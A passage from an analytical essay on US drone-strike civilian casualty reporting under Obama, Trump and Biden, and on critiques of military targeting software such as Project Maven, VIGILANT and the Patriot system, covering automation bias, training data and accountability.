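In Just Security's *I Helped Write the Exec Order on Public Reporting of Lethal Operations*, a former official who helped develop the 2016 requirement described what else was lost. Obama's report gave total strikes and combatant deaths, so readers could work out what share of the dead were civilians. It also kept strikes outside war zones separate from the heavier bombing within them. Because ODNI compiled it, agencies had to check "each other's homework", whereas the Pentagon now reports on itself. The writer accepted that the Obama figures fell well short of a full account,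 since they did not break deaths down by strike or even by region.

Grossman thought the alarm "overblown". He argued that Obama's numbers were too low to be of much use, that Congress would still receive data, and that outside groups and reporters would find the worst mistakes. He combined the Bureau's and New America's figures for Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia and put the civilian share under Obama at 7.3 to 15.5 per cent, compared with 2.3 to 3.7 per cent in the two official counts taken together.

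He is right that reporters can find what officials miss, as they did at Janaale. But finding a mistake does not make the government admit it. The official count was also useful even when it was wrong because, as Grossman himself notes, it showed how far the government's numbers were from everyone else's.

### Whether stricter rules saved lives

The most direct evidence on the strike rules is the Brookings research by Raman, Lushenko and Kreps. They compared civilian deaths in Pakistan before and after the "near certainty" rule and credited the rule with a steep fall in deaths. Because the Obama administration kept its rules secret, they had to estimate when it started applying this one, and chose a date two years before the formal guidance. A different date could change how much of the fall the rule appears to explain.

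Trump's looser rules provide a rough second test. These are Grossman's ranges, drawn from the same two monitoring groups:

| | Obama, 2009–2016 | Trump, 2017 to March 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes in Somalia | 31–35 | 98–103 |
| Civilian share of deaths, Somalia | 0–3.1% | 0–3.2% |
| Civilian share of deaths, Yemen | 11.1–12.2% | 12.7–15.8% |
| Civilian share of deaths, Pakistan | 6.7–18.6% | 0–5.9% |
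| Civilian share of deaths, all three | 7.3–15.5% | 3.0–6.5% |

The overall civilian share fell by more than half, mostly because the United States changed where it was bombing. Grossman explains that militants in Somalia often gathered in training camps away from civilians, so more strikes there lowered the average. The fall therefore doesn't show that the looser rules did no harm. In Yemen the civilian share rose a little, but this is weak evidence against the rules because the counts are rough and some of the strikes predated them.

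Grossman also disputes that Trump transformed the drone war. Strikes in Yemen continued at about the rate of Obama's last year, and Obama authorised almost as many strikes in Somalia in 2016 as in his previous seven years combined. But strikes in Somalia later rose to roughly three times the 2016 level, so Atherton was right about the direction of the change.

### Biden's rules and their reversal

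In October 2022 Biden tightened the rules again in a memorandum that the government later partly declassified. According to Kokotakis (2023), operators needed the president's permission to strike suspected militants outside Iraq and Syria, and "near certainty" that they would harm no civilians.

The Pentagon also adopted an action plan on civilian harm that year, after public anger over attacks such as the 2021 Kabul strike. Allam (2026) writes in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the plan called for staff to map where civilians were before an attack and analyse the risks to them. Instruction 3000.17 followed in December 2023 and required commands to assess reports of harm in a standard way and accept those that were "more likely than not" true. Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett (2026) add in *From Promise to Peril* that the instruction required the Pentagon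 to publish information on civilian harm every quarter. It also offered commanders a range of responses, including apologies, medical care, repairs and payments.

Congress provided $3 million a year for condolence payments, but the Pentagon often reported paying little or nothing, even when it admitted harming civilians.

On 30 January 2025, Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum and restored his own first-term rules, which the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026) describes as still in use. CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* reported that the change broadened whom commanders could target. A defence official told Air Force Times (2025) that senior officers could now fire without White House approval if the target already had an official terrorist designation. Military leaders had complained that the old process was too slow for targets who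 might soon move.

The civilian harm plan fared worse, although nobody repealed the instruction. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the programme against the advice of senior officers, according to Rose and Allam (2026) in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*. Its staff fell from 40 to nine by the end of the 2025 financial year. The Pentagon also scrapped a database of records and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work, according to Turse (2026) in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*.

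In May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the department had not fully carried out any of the plan's 11 objectives, and might be breaking a policy that federal law requires it to have. Some of that failure predates Trump's second term, since the review covered the period from 2022. But military officials told the inspector general that eliminating the staff and money "increases the risk of civilian casualties" (quoted in The Intercept, 2026). By August, Rose and Allam had reported that the Pentagon might restore part of the programme.

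### What the government reported for 2025

The Pentagon's report on 2025 reached Congress in August 2026, more than three months after the 1 May deadline that Trump's 2019 order had cited. The Department of War accepts in the report that it killed 153 civilians and injured 243. The Department of Defense's report for 2024 listed two killed and two injured. All the deaths in 2025 came from three air strikes in Yemen that April, during the campaign against the Houthi movement. The deadliest strike killed 80 civilians at the port of Ras Isa, and another killed 68 at a migrant detention centre in Saada.

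The investigators visited none of the three sites and interviewed no witnesses because they considered the area too dangerous. The department also decided against condolence payments in all three cases. It still states that every operation in 2025 followed the good practices in the part of Obama's order that remains in force, which include offering such payments where appropriate.

Outside counts are higher, as they were in 2016. The Yemen Data Project, a monitoring group, recorded at least 238 civilians killed in the same campaign, according to The Intercept's *Total Whitewash* (2026). New America's data show 126 US operations in Somalia in 2025. The department confirmed no civilian deaths there from that year and had three reports still under review. Zahn (2026), in *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps*, says the military has yet to account for dozens of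 the year's victims.

Whether the dead are classed as civilians matters most in the boat strikes. The department found that its operations in the Caribbean and eastern Pacific had probably caused no civilian casualties in 2025. The Intercept reports that the boat strikes killed more than 120 civilians that year. The administration calls the dead "narcoterrorists", but a senior officer said in a classified briefing that some of those killed in the first attack may have been victims of human trafficking. Counting 120 of the dead as civilians would raise the official total for the year from 153 to 273.

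Another 15 incidents in Yemen were still under assessment. Central Command, the headquarters responsible, must also investigate strikes from the war that the United States and Israel launched against Iran in February 2026. An official told The Intercept that Central Command's civilian harm team had shrunk from ten people to one.

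## How does Atherton connect the drone record to software that picks targets?

Atherton argues that targeting software depends on the same fallible choices as a drone strike and makes them harder to see. He makes the case most fully in *How Silicon Valley Is Helping the Pentagon Automate Finding Targets* (Atherton, 2022), an investigation for the news site Military.com. The article is about decision-support systems, which analyse intelligence or propose targets but leave the decision to a person.

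### What Project Maven and VIGILANT do

Drones had given the American military far more video than its analysts could watch. In April 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven to have software label the objects in that video, which three-person teams had been doing by eye. The software marks objects first, and analysts then check the marks. After its employees protested in 2018, Google announced that it would not renew its contract to work on Maven.

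VIGILANT attracted much less attention. The Air Force Research Laboratory commissioned it in 2016 from Kitware, a New York software company. Atherton worked from contract documents that became public in October 2021 through a freedom of information request. The first contract covered only satellite images and listed civilian uses such as mapping crop damage. A second, in February 2018, added images from aircraft, including drones. It also called for "change detection", in which software compares a new image of a place with older ones and flags the differences. If the software could recognise the same vehicle in satellite and drone images, analysts could follow it across a country and perhaps find the insurgents its driver visited. Atherton points out that every step can fail, starting with recognising the vehicle.

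In September 2020 the Air Force asked Kitware for recognition models that it could train in hours instead of the months or years existing ones took. It also wanted as much of the software as possible to run on the aircraft or satellite itself.

Onboard processing could change what "human in the loop" means. The Air Force still specified that a user would be involved, but if the aircraft analyses its own images and sends down only the result, the person on the ground sees a label without the images it is based on. Atherton concludes that this person would "at best" be approving the software's assessment, with no option to review the data. He infers this from the contract, not from seeing anyone use the system, and engineers could reduce the problem by sending the image along with the label.

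### Training data and false confidence

Recognition software learns from examples. The military had none for some rare objects, so Kitware built 3D models of them to train the software. Technology companies often use such synthetic data, but Atherton sees a particular danger in using it to choose targets, because someone must first imagine what the target looks like.

Atherton gives the example of a chemical weapons plant. If designers expect such a plant to have certain tanks outside, and train the software to find buildings with those tanks, it may pick out a harmless factory that looks the same. The analyst sees a match and may not know that the pattern began as a guess. Atherton describes the result as "imagined fears, coded through AI into legibility".

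He also cites a test that Air Force Major General Daniel Simpson had described that month. Developers had trained a program to recognise a missile from one angle. When they showed it the same missile from a different angle, it was right only 25 per cent of the time, but its confidence was 90 per cent. Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm. One test can't establish how often such programs fail, but this one shows that a program's confidence score may say little about its accuracy outside the conditions it was trained for.

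Atherton concludes that AI mostly adds "a kind of distancing" between fallible human decisions and "the false certainty of algorithmic assessment". People still decide where to point the cameras and what the software should look for. An analyst who suspects that a driver is a bomber can remember that this is a suspicion, but once software has turned that suspicion into a score, the next person in the chain may mistake it for a measurement.

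Liz O'Sullivan, whom Atherton interviewed, fears that the military will use its "horrible track record of drone violence" to train a model and so "lock in" its mistakes. She left the AI company Clarifai in January 2019 over its work on Maven. According to The Markup, an American technology news site, she advises the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, so she is a committed opponent of these weapons.

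This could happen because official records often list the dead as militants when nobody has established who they were. Suppose the records show 100 strikes on militants, but 20 of them actually hit civilians. Software that reproduced all 100 decisions would score 100 per cent against the records but be wrong in a fifth of cases. Testing it on more of the same records would not expose the error.

Neither O'Sullivan nor Atherton shows that anyone has trained software this way. Maven's developers were labelling objects, and a mistaken strike on a lorry doesn't make the label "lorry" wrong. The argument applies better to software that judges whether a person is a militant. Responsible Statecraft, an American foreign policy magazine, goes further and states that targeting AI already has the same confusion between civilian and combatant behaviour as signature strikes. Outsiders would need access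 to the training data to confirm that.

### The Patriot shootdowns

In a Brookings article, *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, Atherton discusses an older weapon, the Patriot air-defence system. American crews using it shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

On 22 March the system classified a British Tornado jet as a missile that homes in on radars. The crew followed its recommendation and fired in self-defence, killing both airmen. The equipment that should have identified the jet as friendly had also failed, and the battery's communications suite was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the airspace. In the other shootdown, which killed the pilot, the system classified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. According to a 2019 report that Atherton quotes, the operator approved the system's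 recommendation to fire "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him".

This is an example of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it. Atherton describes the problem without using the term. He quotes John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who helped the Army study the shootdowns and wrote that humans are "very poor" at monitoring an automated system and stepping in when it fails.

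The Army had also prepared its crews for heavy missile attacks that never came. In the first 30 days there were nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot batteries might have had to counter, and 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. As in the signature-strike example, even a very accurate system would then produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that it detects every real missile and mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile on only 0.1 per cent of flights:

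false alarms = 41,000 × 0.001 = 41

share of alarms that are real = 9 ÷ (9 + 41) = 18 per cent

At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, more than four out of five alarms would be wrong. For half of them to be right, the rate would have to fall to about one in 4,500 flights. The 0.1 per cent figure is invented. Crews shot down two friendly aircraft, not 41, so either the system made fewer errors than this or people and procedures caught most of them.

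Software also adds errors by widening the search. If it lets the military examine ten times as much drone video, and its error rate stays the same, it will flag about ten times as many innocent people.

However, a Patriot crew may have only seconds to decide, while a drone crew can often watch for hours, so automation bias may be easier to resist in a drone strike. Atherton also warns against blaming the automation alone, since working communications or identification equipment might have saved the Tornado. The Army has since limited its crews to manual mode against aircraft, so that a person decides when to fire, but they typically engage ballistic missiles in automatic mode.

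### Human control and accountability

Atherton had earlier explained the debate over human control in The New York Times Magazine, in *Are Killer Robots the Future of War?* (Atherton, 2018). Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch told him that campaigners wanted people to control both the selection of targets and the use of force against them. By her standard, someone who approves a target without seeing the evidence controls the use of force but has very little control over the selection.

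Tony Cerri, who had overseen data science at the US Army's training command, gave Atherton the opposite view. He said that a soldier fighting in a city where the enemy uses human shields is "going to make a mistake", and that a robot that can process far more data in milliseconds is much less likely to. Atherton replied that machines interpret the world differently from people, so they can behave in unexpected ways. He recalled two booksellers' pricing programs that reacted to each other on Amazon in 2011 until a $70 biology book cost $23 million.

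Unexpected behaviour makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. In a quotation published with *The Wars Over the Horizon*, a 2021 podcast episode from the American magazine New Lines, the speaker says that armies have laws and procedures for human error and can court-martial a 19-year-old, but "it's very hard to court-martial an algorithm". The magazine does not name the speaker, but it was probably Atherton, whom Faisal Al Yafai interviewed for the episode.

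Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, replies to this kind of argument in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). He points out that many human mistakes go unpunished too, because a war crime requires intent, knowledge or recklessness. In one of his examples, a drone operator kills mourners at a funeral, honestly believing they are Taliban fighters. No court could convict the operator of a war crime, even if the belief was grossly negligent. General McKenzie described a mistake of this kind when he defended the 2021 Kabul strike by saying that those responsible had acted in "earnest belief". Heller thinks the important question is whether machines would make such errors more often than soldiers.

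Heller is discussing war crimes, and a court-martial can also try lesser offences, such as neglect of duty, that require no intent. But he shows that having a person fire the weapon does not guarantee that anyone will be held accountable for a mistake.

Software can also put years between a mistake and the death it causes. Laurie Blank of Emory University, quoted in Responsible Statecraft, calls this "temporal accountability collapse" because the error occurs while developers are training the model and is hard to connect to the death later. Heller answers that digital records may help investigators, and that a programmer who knew about a flaw could be guilty even if the officer who used the weapon was not. But that argument depends on someone knowing about the flaw, and a developer who trusted a mislabelled strike record would have made an honest mistake as well.

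### Human error as a reason to automate

Atherton uses the drone record to cast doubt on targeting software, but the same record can also support using it. If people with good cameras and hours to watch still kill civilians by mistake, a machine could make many mistakes and still do better than they do.

Heller argues that critics compare machines with an ideal soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and keeps fear and anger under control. Real soldiers do much worse. In one set of experiments, researchers showed Patriot operators aircraft whose movements gave conflicting signs of whether they were friendly. The operators relied more on misleading information when it came early, and accurate information that came later often failed to change their minds. In another study, 59 per cent of severely sleep-deprived Norwegian cadets were willing to obey an order to shoot at people nobody could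 positively identify as combatants.

He also uses the Kabul strike. The Air Force general who investigated it cited confirmation bias, the habit of giving more weight to evidence that fits an existing belief. The operators expected a bomber in that make and model of car, and they discounted signs that they were wrong, including that a Californian nutrition charity was at the location.

Heller does not think closer supervision would solve the problem. Neither expertise nor warnings stop people from trusting automation too much, he writes, and the more reliable a machine is, the less its operators check it. He prefers "meaningful human certification", an idea he takes from the researcher M. L. Cummings. Before the fighting began, when they had time to think, people would choose lawful targets and make sure the weapon could find them at least as well as soldiers could.

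Time to think did not prevent the errors in the drone record. The Kabul operators had eight hours and were in no danger. Officials set the criteria for signature strikes in advance and away from any battlefield, yet some of those criteria could fit almost any group of armed men. Certification might still produce fewer mistakes than a decision in combat, as Heller expects, but someone would have to examine the criteria as carefully as they examine the machine. His claim that autonomous weapons will eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers is only a prediction.

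Lewis is more cautious. In a paper for CNA (2018), he concludes from the misidentifications in Afghanistan that a human in the loop at the moment of firing "will not eliminate the risks to civilians". He wants people to use judgement throughout the targeting process, for example by learning what normal civilian life in an area looks like before an operation starts. He also asks governments to compare how often autonomous and ordinary weapons hit the wrong people, which would test Heller's prediction.

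Lewis sees one advantage that only machines have, which is that a commander can accept losing them. A soldier who may be under attack has a strong reason to shoot first, but a machine can wait or move closer to find out whether the threat is real. Atherton endorses this proposal in his Brookings article and advises designers to put machines at risk before civilians or troops.

The proposal suits the Patriot cases, in which crews fired to protect themselves. It would have helped less in Uruzgan or Kabul, where the drones already had nobody on board and the pressure to attack came from a supposed threat to the special operations unit on the ground or the crowds at the airport. Commanders may be willing to lose a drone by waiting, but they won't accept losing those people as easily.

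### Signature strikes as a precedent

Bell (2025), in *Navigating the Minefield*, treats signature strikes, landmines and unrestricted submarine warfare as precedents for autonomous weapons. Bell, an Army colonel, wrote the paper as a US Army War College fellow at Duke University. He argues that choosing targets by their behaviour weakened human control, and that secrecy about the criteria made it hard to tell whether an operator, analyst, commander or politician was responsible for a mistake.

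Bell overstates how automated these strikes were. He writes that they delegated authority to "algorithmic data analysis", but the officials in ProPublica's compilation mostly described people interpreting surveillance. He also calls Obama's 2013 strike guidance "PPG-28", apparently confusing it with a directive on signals intelligence. Signature strikes do resemble autonomous weapons in a narrower way, since with either, someone can choose a pattern in advance and the weapon then kills people who fit it without anyone knowing their names.

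Atherton's recommendations include software whose reasoning a commander can inspect and a record of every attack that investigators can audit. He also thinks the lowest-risk drones are those that need explicit human authorisation for each attack. But humans authorised signature strikes too, so the precedent he cites suggests that records and inspection matter more than approval.

### Targeting software and policy in 2026

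Four years after Atherton wrote about VIGILANT, the United States was using Maven in its war with Iran. In Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, the journalist Katrina Manson says the military is using it in combat on a larger scale than ever before. Central Command said it had hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and about 12,000 by the time she spoke. The command acknowledged using several AI tools but did not name Maven.

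A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Manson cautions that AI is not necessarily the reason for such numbers. The rate also does not show how long anyone spent on each target, since many officers work at once and planners can select targets before a war. According to Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare*, an officer reviews the recommendations of the Maven Smart System, the current version, and either authorises a strike or passes the target on for further approval. This review keeps a human in the loop, but Atherton's concern about how much of the evidence that person examines still applies.

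Marijan, in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, warns that human judgement may become "procedural rather than reflective" as software speeds up targeting. She begins with an American attack that hit a girls' school in southern Iran and killed at least 157 people, mainly pupils. The deaths alone do not establish that software helped choose the school. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Synthesized Command & Control*, argue that by the time an AI system presents a strike for a person's approval, it is too late for meaningful control. Like Lewis, they want people to exercise control earlier.

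American policy on autonomy mostly concerns the weapon itself. Pentagon Directive 3000.09 does not count software that recommends targets to an officer as an autonomous weapon, even if the officer accepts every recommendation. *AI Safety* (Lewis, 2019), a plan written for the US Navy, identifies decision aids as a separate safety risk. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, an interview with Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the office that rewrote the directive, also identifies the real danger as "generals over-trusting their dashboards".

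On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* links the update to a wider change that would treat the whole "kill chain", from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. The rules would then cover much of the software Atherton wrote about.

The Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic also centred on weapons that act alone. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that Anthropic refused to let the military use its products for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of US citizens, and that the Pentagon rejected those limits on 27 February 2026. Vision of Humanity reports that the company's model, Claude, was already part of the Maven Smart System, where it put intelligence reports into plain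 language for officers. Neither of Anthropic's limits ruled out this kind of decision support.

International talks also separate autonomous weapons from other military AI. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva under a UN convention since 2014, and Lewis's 2018 paper urged them to also consider software that helps identify targets. In June 2026, separate informal exchanges in Geneva covered military AI more broadly, and Human Rights Watch prepared *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) for them. The United States, China, Russia and Israel refused to sign the joint declaration at a summit in Spain on responsible military AI, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.
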